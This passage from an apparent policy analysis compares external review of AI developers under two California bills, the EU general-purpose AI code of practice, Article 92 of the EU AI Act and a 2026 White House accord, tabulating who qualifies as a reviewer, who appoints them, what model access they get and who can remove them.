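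Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature's summary of the final law lists neither bar. The law's general ban on impaired independence might still prevent auditors from auditing a recent employer, but they could apparently join a client right after an audit. The law requires the auditor to give its report to the client, and the summary lists no duty to publish it.

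The EU has two arrangements. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of models with systemic risk to appoint qualified outside evaluators. According to Fortune, developers must give these evaluators free access. The code allows exceptions, for instance when a developer has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Article 92 of the AI Act is stronger because the European Commission can itself appoint experts, who must be independent of AI providers, and request access to a model, including its source code. The Commission can use this power to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a company complies when the information it already has is not enough.

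| Rule | Who qualifies | Who appoints | Guaranteed access | Who can remove a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Organisations with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks | The state agency designates them; developers choose whether to use one | None in the legislature's summary | The agency regulates them; the summary gives no procedure |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors who meet the independence rules | The client, in the ordinary course of business | None in the legislature's summary | The agency, by striking the auditor from the registry |
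| EU code of practice | Qualified evaluators independent of the developer | The developer | Free access to the model | The developer, by ending the contract |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Experts independent of AI providers | The European Commission | The model and, if requested, its source code | The Commission |

The Associated Press reported that the White House accord President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 also provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court could make a company keep an auditor whose findings it disliked. Article 92 is the only one of these arrangements that takes both the choice of reviewer and the decision about access away from the developer, and it applies when a regulator already has questions about a model.
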